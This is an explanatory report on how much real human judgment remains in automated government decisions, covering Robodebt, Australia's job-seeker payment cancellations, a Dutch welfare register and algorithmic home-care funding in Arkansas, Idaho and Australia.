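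A study of one Dutch city's register shows that even a more detailed entry can leave things out. The city's caseworkers use Avola, software that applies the rules of welfare law, to help determine who is eligible for benefits. The city states in its register that Avola makes no automatic decisions and that the caseworker has the final word. For *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues interviewed city staff and held workshops where staff, ombudsman employees and campaigners mapped how the system worked. They then used a method from safety engineering to trace how its safeguards might fail.

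A campaigner pointed out that the register couldn't show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They might be short of time, or might have to justify any departure from Avola's recommendation in a report for quality assurance staff. If those staff check only departures, they can catch a caseworker who wrongly overrides a recommendation but not one who wrongly follows it.

The register also recorded that the city had carried out a fundamental rights assessment, but not the assessment's findings. De Troya and colleagues obtained the document and found that the city had not tracked Avola's errors. When asked for error measures, officials had written that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The city therefore had no figures to show that its caseworkers were catching Avola's mistakes.

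The study had only eight participants, none of them caseworkers, and its accounts of people wrongly losing benefits are hypothetical. It is good evidence that the register can't establish whether caseworkers have effective discretion, but it doesn't show that caseworkers lack it.

### Disclosure in Australia

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) searched the websites of 23 agencies in October 2025 to see whether the public could find out that an agency automates decisions (*Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*). Legislation authorised all 23 to make decisions by computer. Four disclosed that they did so, nine mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they used them, and ten did not mention them. None had published a policy on when or how to automate decisions.

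The 19 agencies were not necessarily hiding anything. An agency can have the authority to automate without using it, and the OAIC did not ask the agencies what they did. It found outside evidence of automation at only two of the agencies that had not disclosed any.

One of these, a regulator, stated on its website that it didn't use AI in compliance or decision-making without human oversight. The OAIC found that the regulator's online portal calculated fees automatically. Both statements could be true, since a fee calculator need not involve AI, but a reader of the website could easily have concluded that people made all the agency's decisions.

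The review was also not designed to detect de facto automated decisions. An agency could disclose every decision its computers formally make and still leave out a tool whose recommendations officials almost always accept. A wider duty is due to begin on 10 December 2026, when organisations covered by Australian privacy law will have to disclose when a computer program makes or substantially shapes decisions that significantly affect people, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

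### What an accurate description would contain

An accurate description has to cover each stage of a decision and what happens to the people who drop out at each one. It should include how many cases staff open and how long they spend on them, though opening a file doesn't prove that anyone read it. It also needs to cover what information staff have besides the tool's output, what they must do to depart from that output, and what happens if they do nothing. The share of known errors that staff catch in a test should be included too.

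For the job with 200 applicants, such a description might read: "Software ranked all 200 applications. A manager opened 20, spent an average of 12 minutes on each, and could see the CVs as well as the scores. The manager could interview anyone without permission, but the system rejected the 180 unopened applications after a week. In a test, we placed ten strong applications near the bottom of the ranking, and the manager found none of them." An employer could take most of this from records its recruitment software already keeps, but would have to run the test itself.

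## Australian inquiries into Robodebt and automatic payment cancellations

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported, and demanded repayment where it inferred that they had under-reported. It began in 2015, and in November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based on averaged tax data alone. The government gave the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme more than 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses gave evidence, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Although the commission had far more material than most outsiders do, it had so little direct evidence of what happened that it had to piece together much of the story from emails and briefings.

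The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits through an agency called Centrelink, designed and ran the scheme. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for welfare policy.

### From an officer's review to an automatic debt

DHS had matched tax data against its own records for years, but before 2015 a mismatch only prompted an officer to look at the file. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment, according to the overview of the Commission's report, reprinted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). An officer checked the file and contacted the recipient to see if there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to provide more specific payment details. These included dates so the officer could verify when the person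 had earned the money, according to Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*.

Australian law bases each fortnightly benefit payment on what the person earns in that fortnight, but the income figure the tax office received from an employer covered a longer period, often the whole financial year.

Under Robodebt, DHS wrote to recipients and told them to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain it or agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging. Where the average would have reduced the person's benefit, DHS treated the difference as a debt. It took repayments out of current benefits, and it could use debt collectors or seize tax refunds to recover money from former recipients.

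The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Publications* explains that the consulting firm Deloitte mapped how DHS used tax data before and during the scheme. The maps cover four stages: choosing people, matching identities, matching incomes, and calculating and notifying debts. In the exhibit list in the Commission's *Day 44 − Hearing Block 4, 8 March 2023* (2023), one map of the first stage covers both the old process and the 2016 online system, but the last two stages have separate maps for each system. This and the Commission's list of five differences suggest that the process changed most after DHS had spotted a possible overpayment.

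| | Before 2015 | Under Robodebt | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax data | A reason to open a file | Enough to raise a debt | Confirmation by the employer or recipient |
| Finding evidence | The officer's job, with legal powers to question employers | The recipient's job | The officer's own inquiries |
| Averaging | Limited use, often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic unless DHS accepted other information | Asking whether the average matched actual earnings |
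| Staff | An officer handled the review | Online, with as few staff as possible | A person reading the file |
| Years covered | Reviewed annually | Several past years at once | No check, but the evidence was older |

Losing the employer's dates mattered most, because they were the only evidence in the old process that came from neither the tax record nor the recipient. It was also harder for recipients to supply the same evidence themselves, because DHS was asking about earnings from up to five years earlier. At the start of the scheme, its own website said that people needed to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed and others were unhelpful, and some recipients were too embarrassed to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

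### A false debt from accurate figures

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the financial year and then loses her job. She spends the other 13 fortnights on benefits and correctly reports that she earned nothing. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her A$26,000 during the year. Averaging turns that into A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

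Under a simplified version of the benefit rules, a person can earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and then loses 60 cents for every further dollar. The software calculates:

- overpayment per fortnight: 0.60 × (1,000 − 150) = A$510
- total over 13 fortnights: 13 × 510 = A$6,630

She actually owes nothing. DHS could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the demand to A$7,293. The penalty was meant for failing to report a change in income, but the Commission found no sign that anyone had considered whether an averaged figure could prove such a failure.

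Her employer's figure, her own reports and the arithmetic are all correct. The debt comes entirely from the assumption that she earned the same amount all year, which one call to the employer would have disproved. If the employer had told the tax office that she worked only from July to December, the software could have averaged her pay over those months and found no debt. But employers didn't have to give employment dates more precise than the financial year.

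Averaging can also miss real overpayments. Someone who was on benefit all year, earned A$300 every second fortnight and reported none of it would owe 13 × 0.60 × 150 = A$1,170 under the same rule. Over 26 fortnights, those earnings average A$150 a fortnight, the most a person can earn before the payment is reduced, so the software would find no debt.

The system also had ordinary software faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. DHS could have fixed these faults without changing the scheme, but a fault-free system would still have sent the woman a demand for A$6,630.

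### Silence and agreement

The outcome of most cases depended on the default used when nobody supplied better evidence, and DHS had reason to expect that few people would supply any. In its 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact. Many of the people it wanted to reach had left the benefit system years earlier, and DHS wrote to their last known postal address or to an online government account they might no longer check. Some first heard of the debt from a debt collector.

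People who replied to the letter could still receive an averaged debt. The letter told them to confirm their employer's name and their earnings for the period. If the woman in the example truthfully confirmed that she had earned A$26,000 that year, DHS would average that amount without having warned her that it would do so. To avoid the debt, she had to realise that averaging the correct figure would produce a wrong result, and then prove when she had earned the money.

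By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging. If the contact rate was still 40%, as in the pilots, and DHS averaged the income of everyone who did not make contact, those people would account for 60 of the 76 percentage points. The other 16 points would be people who made contact but still received an averaged debt. This is a rough estimate because the online system's contact rate may have differed from the pilots'.

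The 76% measures how often DHS demanded money without adequate evidence. The Federal Court later declared, in settling a case, that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. Some of these people did owe money, and the Commission could not establish how many, so the figure is not an error rate.

### The savings target and the warnings

The government expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt itself. The Department of Human Services (DHS) had identified 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year, officers would have needed about 43 years to review them all. From September 2016, DHS sent 20,000 notices a week, a rate that would cover the same list in about 43 weeks.

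Such a rate was possible only if DHS staff did very little. Employees setting up the system left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to make people respond online, and compliance officers had instructions to send callers back to the website. The savings estimate was also too optimistic about the debts, because a mismatch was not necessarily an overpayment and officers had already reviewed the roughly 20,000 most promising files for each of those years, which had probably yielded most of the money.

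In late 2014, before the scheme began, DSS's lawyers warned the department that averaging might be unlawful because the law was based on actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, DHS officials told two ministers that, in DSS's view, the plan would need new legislation. Within weeks, the officials preparing the proposal for Cabinet had written that it needed none. They did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way DHS assessed income would not change.

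The faults became obvious once the notices went out in large numbers. In December 2016, the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community services, wrote to the minister about the inaccurate averages and the difficulty of finding old payslips. Newspapers reported many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts. DHS paused the online system in January 2017 to make improvements, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), but it did not abandon averaging.

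The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had a chance to stop the scheme in 2017. His report that year plainly described how the system filled gaps in people's information with averaged tax data, but he concluded that it raised accurate debts "based on the available information". By that standard, the woman's A$6,630 debt was accurate too, since the software calculated it correctly from the only data it had. DSS had assured him that the system was lawful, and he left the question of legal authority out of his report. Ministers cited the report for years afterwards as proof that the scheme was sound.

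Appeals corrected individual debts but did not change the method. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside a number of debts because averaging alone could not prove what a person had earned. DHS followed the tribunal's directions in each case but otherwise ignored the decisions, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish them. In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz advised DSS in a draft that averaging tax data to determine entitlement was not permissible. DSS did not have the draft finalised or act on it.

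Under pressure from two Federal Court challenges, the government stopped raising debts on averaged data alone in November 2019. DHS ended the first challenge by recalculating the applicant's debt as zero from other evidence, which avoided a ruling on averaging. The Solicitor-General then advised in September 2019 that averaged data could not support a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The government settled the second challenge that November.

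### More staff, the same evidence

DHS brought people back into the process by hiring large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries, because the online system worked so badly. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says these staff lacked the expertise for the job, and cites evidence that Centrelink refused to review debts unless people supplied payslips or bank statements. The new staff could explain the process to callers, but hiring them did not restore the earlier practice of making inquiries with employers.

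The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2019 follow-up report, *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising*, found that clearer communication had made the process fairer and easier to use. DHS had tested a new online system with users before introducing it in October 2018, and had published guidance on using its legal powers to help people who couldn't get income information themselves. This guidance nearly restored the lost verification step. But DHS still used averaged income when it accepted no better evidence, and the legal problem remained.

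The clearest evidence that adding staff was not enough predates the online system. In 2015, DHS ran a pilot and a manual version of the scheme in which staff handled the cases but still relied on tax data to raise a debt if the person didn't respond. The parliamentary account dates the removal of the employer check to November 2016, when the online system was already running, but according to the Commission, tax data had begun to replace that check in the manual version in 2015.

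A case in the manual version could therefore end in the same debt that the software would later produce, even with a human in the loop. Of the four conditions for a real human decision, the missing one was information from outside the tool. Giving each officer more time with the same tax figure would not have helped the woman in the example, because the figure did not show when she had worked.

### Harm, cost and the number of people affected

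People who owed nothing had to spend weeks proving it, and the Commission had no doubt that some paid because they couldn't prove it. Families already struggling to pay their bills received demands at Christmas. News reports at the time included an account of a young man's suicide. Even people who owed something couldn't find out how much or why, because the notices didn't explain the calculation.

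The government agreed in May 2020 to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, after the Solicitor-General advised that it was bound to lose part of a class action. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It settled the class action that November. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* (2023) put the compensation at A$112 million and reported that 54% of recipients had got less than A$300 and a quarter less than A$50.

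The scheme also failed to save money. The Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* records the minister, Bill Shorten, reading out the Commission's estimates. Running the scheme and winding it back cost about A$971 million, or about A$565 million after subtracting the estimated savings, which implies savings of roughly A$406 million.

Published counts of the people affected differ because they measure different things. The figure of 381,000 covers people who received refunds, so it leaves out anyone who had a debt but never paid any of it. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher count of more than 500,000 victims, and may use a broader definition of a victim. The 866,857 possible overpayments were data mismatches, and one person could have several.

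### How far Robodebt was creep

Parts of Robodebt look like automation creep. DHS was already matching tax data and sometimes averaging income, and it extended both until they replaced work that officers had done. It also rushed the online system into national use without properly evaluating the pilot or testing the screens on users, so some of what went wrong was unplanned.

But DHS made the central change deliberately. It set out to reduce human involvement, and preferably eliminate it, because the savings depended on this. The employees who left out the phone number did so knowingly. The Commission also found it "not credible" that any of those closest to the Cabinet proposal could have believed the plan no longer involved averaging.

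The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated whether six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it had behaved corruptly. In its March 2026 report on the investigation, Operation Myrtleford, it found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a DHS general manager, had intentionally misled DSS officers in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

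It found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. They included Kathryn Campbell, who had headed DHS, and Scott Morrison, the social services minister who had approved development of the plan in 2015. The investigators did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The findings concern particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018, so clearing someone of corruption does not endorse how they ran or supervised the scheme.

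Both findings of corruption concern deception about how the scheme worked or whether it was lawful. Robodebt therefore fits neither the open removal of discretion in Dutch traffic fines nor the gradual drift in Dutch student grants. Officials planned the change and described it to Cabinet as no change. Anyone who relied on that description would have missed it, just as they would miss gradual drift. Better monitoring of staff workloads would not have prevented the change, but an honest account of averaging in the Cabinet proposal might have. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) accordingly recommended that any legal advice on whether a budget proposal needs new legislation should accompany it to Cabinet. It also recommended publishing the rules that automated systems apply, and considering a body to audit them.

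### Payments that software kept cancelling

A second Australian case, the Targeted Compliance Framework, involved much less planning. Introduced in 2018, it penalises job seekers who don't complete tasks such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and Services Australia, which took over from DHS, pays the benefits and imposes the most serious penalties. A large, mostly automated computer system supports both agencies.

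The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how job seekers can lose their payments. A job seeker who misses a task without a valid reason may get a demerit. After three demerits, the outside company or charity that manages the person's job search interviews them about whether they can meet their requirements. After five, Services Australia also assesses whether they can. People it considers capable enter a "penalty zone", where the first failure costs them one week's payment, the second costs two weeks', and the third ends the payment. They must then wait four weeks and reapply.

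Before each of these penalties, a Services Australia officer considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the officer was not satisfied and recorded a third failure, the software cancelled the payment automatically. At first this caused no legal difficulty, because under the law the decision-maker "must" cancel in those circumstances. Once the officer had decided about the excuse, there was nothing left to decide before the software cancelled the payment.

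In April 2022, Parliament changed "must" to "may". An officer who rejected the excuse now also had to consider whether cancellation was an appropriate response. The officer could, for example, leave the payment in place for someone who missed a morning appointment for no good reason but turned up later that day. But the software still cancelled the payment as soon as the officer recorded the failure, and officers did not consider the new question themselves. An officer who thought cancellation too harsh could apparently have prevented it only by accepting an excuse they didn't believe.

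An officer therefore made a real decision about the excuse in every case, but nobody decided whether to cancel the payment. A log of officers' decisions could show that they assessed excuses carefully without revealing that nobody had made the decision to cancel. This problem is harder to spot than excessive caseloads, because an officer with ample time to read the file would have produced the same cancellation.

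### How both agencies missed the change

DEWR had drafted the amendment believing that it would support existing practice. A legislature can do this by writing the practice into law, as the Dutch legislature did for student grants. But the amendment that Australia's Parliament enacted gave officers a broad discretion that the practice didn't include. DEWR's policy team assumed that its lawyers understood how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the amendment meant.

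Services Australia nearly caught the mistake in April 2021, when its staff asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and called it "critically important" to meet. After a meeting four days later, DEWR wrote that the bill was not meant to change any processes and that it understood Services Australia had found no effects on its own processes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman saw no evidence that Services Australia raised the question again.

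The agencies' routine checks did not find the error either. Services Australia's quality system checked for decisions the law didn't support, but the staff running it believed the law allowed automatic cancellation. DEWR tested whether its software followed the department's business rules, but the Ombudsman could not establish that those tests compared the rules with the legislation. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. They sent draft advice in March 2024, but DEWR did not pause the cancellations until July, almost ten months after it first heard of the problem.

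As a safeguard, the same 2022 Act also required DEWR's head to establish a Digital Protections Framework, covering matters such as fairness, privacy and transparency in online employment services. DEWR drafted one but postponed it after the Robodebt report to wait for a government-wide approach to automated decisions. More than three years after Parliament required the framework, DEWR still had not established it.

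An outside review by Deloitte in June 2025 found much wider problems. Deloitte concluded that the system was increasingly unstable and that it could not vouch for the decisions the system produced. These findings deserve some caution. According to the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), Deloitte reissued its report after an academic pointed out problems, and the original contained three nonexistent academic references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The Ombudsman's finding that the cancellations were unlawful doesn't depend on Deloitte's review, since it follows from the wording of the Act and the agencies' own account of their process.

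### Who lost payments, and what they got back

The unlawful cancellations affected 964 people. Some accounts, such as IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*, report 9,642 because the Ombudsman's first report prints the number with a footnote marker "2" after it, and the two together read as 9642 in plain text. Information Age gives 1,009, which includes 45 more people whose payments the system cancelled under a different section of the Act after DEWR had paused cancellations.

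The second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), puts the number of unlawful decisions at 985, affecting 964 people. It also cites a *Guardian* headline about more than 300,000 illegal cancellations. That figure relates to concerns about the other section, which the Ombudsman noted but did not investigate.

First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the main employment service over roughly the same period. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or difficulty reading. An officer using the new discretion could have considered such circumstances. The figures don't show how many payments officers would have chosen not to cancel, because no officer considered the question at the time.

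The second report also raises doubts about how well officers could decide the question they did consider, which was whether a person's excuse was acceptable. The job-search companies and charities gave Services Australia too little information to investigate failures properly, and reviewers overturned a high proportion of these providers' own decisions. An officer might therefore know little about the person's circumstances beyond what the provider had chosen to record. In the penalty zone, the system also suspended payments automatically as soon as someone missed a task. The Ombudsman recommended that people should ideally get five days to make contact or give a reason before a suspension, which would make keeping the payment the default.

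By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80, or about A$1,445 each. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had reviewed all the cancellations and recommended immediate compensation for 651 people. Those it turned down could ask for a second review if they supplied more information, and 54 had done so. The Ombudsman found this unfair, because people had to track down old records to get compensation for the agencies' mistake. Robodebt had put recipients in much the same position by asking them for payslips from years before. DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it on the day the report came out, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025).

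## Home care set by formula in the United States and Australia

Home care programmes pay for someone to help an older or disabled person wash, dress, eat and get around. In Arkansas, Idaho and Australia, an assessor still visits to ask the questions, but a formula determines how much help the person gets. Much like the officers in Australia's job-seeker penalty system, these assessors make real judgments, but software turns them into an outcome that the assessors can't change.

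### Arkansas: from nurses to care groups

American states run Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, under federal rules. A state can use Medicaid money to provide home care for people who would otherwise need to be in an institution. For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of care each person got, according to Midpage (2017).

Until 2013, a state nurse in Arkansas visited each person, asked about 30 questions and set their hours of home care, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*. The state then introduced a questionnaire with more than 280 questions, but nurses still set the hours, up to 56 a week for disabled adults. From January 2016, nurses still used the questionnaire but no longer set the hours. Instead, a set of algorithms called Resource Utilization Groups sorted each person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed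 number of hours. Two people in the same group got the same hours, even if the nurse could see that one needed much more help.

Two of the people whose care the state reduced that year were Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old with Alzheimer's disease. They sued in federal court. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016), the judge ruled that the state had not given adequate notice of the change, and the case affected more than 7,000 people.

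Seven people brought a second case in a state court in January 2017, alleging that the switch had cut hours by an average of 43%. A cut of that size would take someone from eight hours of care a day to about four and a half. The court temporarily stopped the cuts, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017. It also held that the plaintiffs didn't have to go through the state's own appeals first, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. This mattered because an individual appeal can correct one person's hours without changing the formula, just as Robodebt appeals left income averaging in place.

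In May 2018 the trial judge barred the state from using the formula until it adopted the rule properly, because it had given inadequate public notice. The state proposed an emergency rule, and a legislative committee approved it the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The plaintiffs then won a contempt order against the state, but the Supreme Court overturned it. The newspaper reported that a dissenting justice thought the state had used the emergency rule to get around the judge's ban.

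These rulings were about how Arkansas adopted and announced its formula. They are good evidence that the state took the decision away from nurses without properly telling the public, but they don't establish whether the 23 groups matched people's needs. The Idaho litigation examined that question more closely.

### How Idaho's formula sets a budget

Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities an annual budget for care outside an institution. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) explains the calculation in detail. An assessor working for a contractor interviews the person, usually along with a guardian or relative, and fills in a six-page inventory of needs. For using the toilet, for example, the assessor chooses between "independent", "supervision", "assistance" and "total support". The software attaches a dollar amount to each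 answer and adds them all to a starting figure, called the constant:

budget = constant + amount for answer 1 + amount for answer 2 + …

Some of the amounts are negative. For one plaintiff, K.C., the calculation for 2011–12 included these items:

- constant: $24,476.75
- her age: −$3,190.68
- her living situation: +$8,881.87
- subtotal: $30,167.94

Her other answers then raised or lowered the total. The software used the assessor's description of K.C.'s needs to determine how much Medicaid would pay to meet them.

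The person next drew up a care plan that had to fit the budget. A state care manager approved or rejected the plan, and anyone whose plan was rejected could ask for a hearing. The hearing officer could only confirm the rejection or send the plan back, and could not change the budget or approve a service. A person could therefore get a careful human decision about how to spend the money, but could not get more money at the hearing.

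The lawsuit began after Idaho changed the formula in July 2011. Many budgets fell, and the notices gave the new amount without explaining the decrease, according to Midpage (2015). Courthouse News reports that the benchmark budget dropped from $54,965 to $24,476, which matches the constant in K.C.'s calculation. This 55% drop doesn't mean that people lost 55% of their care, because Idaho also changed the amounts it added for each need.

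### Idaho's data and its missing human review

Idaho started with 3,512 past records to build the formula. Its staff threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong, and another 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nobody in the state's systems. One record listed a budget of $24 million for a single person. The staff loaded 998 records into their statistical software, which could use only 733. The court said 66% of the records went unused, but the share calculated from these figures is 79%.

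The state replied that the remaining sample was statistically significant. This is a weak answer, because a large sample can still be skewed. The state's own analyst found that the region around the city of Caldwell had far fewer records than expected for its size, apparently because of a change in record-keeping there. If care cost more in that region, the formula would have given those higher costs too little weight.

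Even with clean data, a formula like this gives too little to people whose care costs much more than that of others with the same answers, because it is built to give roughly the average past cost for those answers. Idaho knew this, and a programme manager estimated that about 15% of the roughly 3,600 participants (540 people) might need more than the formula gave them. The analyst's estimate was up to 10% (360 people). The state pointed out that the average participant spent less than their budget, but the court observed that this doesn't help people whose budgets are too small.

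Idaho once had a process for catching these cases, but the state abolished it. Staff could reconsider a budget, and they raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. That figure probably overstates the formula's error rate, because people with adequate budgets had little reason to ask for reconsideration. If 600 of the 3,600 participants had asked and 62% of them had got an increase, 372 people would have benefited, or about 10% of everyone in the programme, which is close to the analyst's estimate. In that case, reconsideration would have been catching many of the errors the state expected.

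People could still make a narrower appeal, in which one of two programme managers reviewed the file and could raise the budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. Neither the legislature nor the agency had defined this phrase, so the managers used their own judgment. They also didn't tell people why they had refused, so an applicant could hardly argue with the decision.

The state also kept the assessment booklet, the best evidence of a mistake, out of hearings. It cited the publisher's copyright and its fear that people would learn how to answer, though it did let people look at the answers. Assessors scored people's abilities and behaviour in the booklet, which had about 20 pages, then copied the scores by hand onto worksheets. A difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Many participants would have struggled to appeal even with the booklet.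 The court counted 859 who had no guardian and didn't live with a close relative. A manager, when asked, was not aware of anything the state did to make sure that people with nobody to help them could appeal.

The court weighed the participants' potential losses, the risk of error, the value of extra safeguards, and the cost to the state. It ruled in March 2016 that the formula's unreliability arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process. It also found violations in the appeals process, including the undefined standard and the ban on the booklet.

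The court let Idaho keep the formula but told it to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly, to define "health and safety" in writing, and to make sure that everyone who appealed had a competent person to help. Idaho had never checked how many people received too little. A manager testified that the state had always meant to test the tool regularly, but had stopped all testing on legal advice once the lawsuit began.

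A settlement gave participants clearer notices and copies of their scoring booklets (National Law Review, *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*). The dispute then moved to another assessment, the Supports Intensity Scale. In 2023 a federal judge ruled that Idaho must either disclose the scale's user manual to people who needed it for an appeal or find another supplier (Lutz, 2023, *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*). Twenty states and the District of Columbia were then using the scale, according to the ACLU of Idaho, whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs. In 2024, twelve years after the case began, the court appointed a special master to speed it up. The ACLU of Idaho's case page, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, dated November 2025, describes no final judgment.

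### Australia removes the override

Australia's Department of Health, Disability and Ageing began developing its Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire that assessors fill in with an older person, in 2020. One algorithm uses the answers to set a funding level for home care, and another sets the person's priority in the queue. In a small trial in 2022, assessors practised on actors playing older people and could override the result, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

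A larger trial in 2023 produced 22,002 assessments. Documents released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) show that the trial's main purpose was to collect data for refining the funding levels. The department has often cited the number of assessments as a reason to trust the algorithm, but data that helped build a formula are poor evidence of how well it will work for people assessed later.

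The same documents include a review of the trial data by Taylor Fry, a consulting firm. The firm advised that a system meant to determine funding should run for a period before its results are used to set funding. It also found that assessors had rarely used the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. The review's scope did not include whether the system would work well enough to replace a human decision-maker.

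Officials told a Senate hearing in 2026 that the government had decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. The change took effect on 1 November 2025, when a new Aged Care Act and the Support at Home programme began. Under guidance issued just before then, assessors had to accept the algorithm's level for ongoing care at home. The override function remained in the software for a few other purposes, such as end-of-life care and nursing homes. If an assessor used it to move someone from level 3 to level 4, the software would prompt for a reason, and the department planned to raise such cases with the assessor's employer.

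Because of this, an override log from 2026 would give almost no evidence of whether assessors agreed with the algorithm. A very low override rate would mainly show that they were following the rule. Officials at the hearing couldn't say how often the staff who formally make the decision had challenged a result.

Senator David Pocock asked what those staff were for if they couldn't change anything. Julia Atkinson, a senior official, answered that their decision was "to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the answers accurately represented the person. An assessment can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs. The staff may therefore have plenty of time and information, two of the four conditions for a real human decision, but they lack a third, authority.

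### Why written notes don't affect the funding level

Assessors can write notes in the IAT, and in the trials they told the department that they valued this. But the algorithm doesn't use the notes. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes it as rules-based, which means it matches coded answers to funding levels, so what a note says can affect funding only if someone turns it into a coded answer. The algorithm considers what a person can do, how well their needs are already being met, and what the department calls "compounding factors" that make their situation more complex.

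Suppose an assessor records that a man can shower by himself, but adds a note that he has been too frightened to do so since he fell last month. The algorithm counts him as able to shower. The assessor can use the note when writing his support plan, perhaps to suggest a rail and a visit from a carer, but he must pay for these from the funding the algorithm has already set.

Atkinson said that feeding the notes into the algorithm was not practical. The department would need either software to interpret free text, which would make its own errors, or a person to read the notes and adjust the level, which is the override the government removed. An assessor who thinks the man should get more can still change the result by changing the coded answer, which is proper if "needs help" describes him better.

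### What the review figures can show

People who disagree with their funding level have 28 days to ask the department to review it. Between November 2025 and the Senate hearing, the department registered about 800 requests to review assessment organisations' decisions. It had completed 181 of these reviews, and 24 of them (13%) changed the decision.

The algorithm's error rate could be much higher or lower than 13%. Satisfied people don't ask for a review, which pushes the figure up, but others are too ill or confused to ask, or don't know that they can, which pushes it down. The department had also not finished 619 of the 800 reviews. The final share of reviews that led to a change could be anywhere from 3%, if none of those 619 changed anything, to 80%, if all of them did.

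Reviewers may also be answering a different question from the family's. The rules prescribe the criteria for each level, and according to the department they don't allow any ongoing level other than the algorithm's. If reviewers are bound by the same criteria, they can correct a wrong answer about whether a man can shower, but they can't decide that the formula gives too little to people like him. A decision that survived review would then have accurate inputs but could still be a bad one. Idaho's staff could raise a budget because it was too low, and Australian reviewers may have had no such power, so the gap between Idaho's 62% and Australia's 13% can't show which formula is better.

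### The case for a formula

A serious drawback of letting professionals decide is that two people with the same needs can get very different amounts of care. Greg Pugh, who oversees access to home support at the Australian department, told the Senate that under the old system the amount depended on where people lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20–25% of packages nationally at level four, the highest, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. He also pointed to A$4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed.

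The American federal government has made a similar argument. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that when Arkansas was in court over its formula, a federal official told the state it could not go back to letting nurses set hours, because the government would not approve a "subjective" method. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the state had won approval for its programme on the understanding that it would use an objective tool.

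Fairness to people still waiting strengthens the case for a formula. In June 2026, more than 106,000 Australians were waiting for their approved level of home care, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. If funding is limited, an assessor who is generous to one person may delay care for someone still waiting. A formula can at least apply the same limit to everyone.

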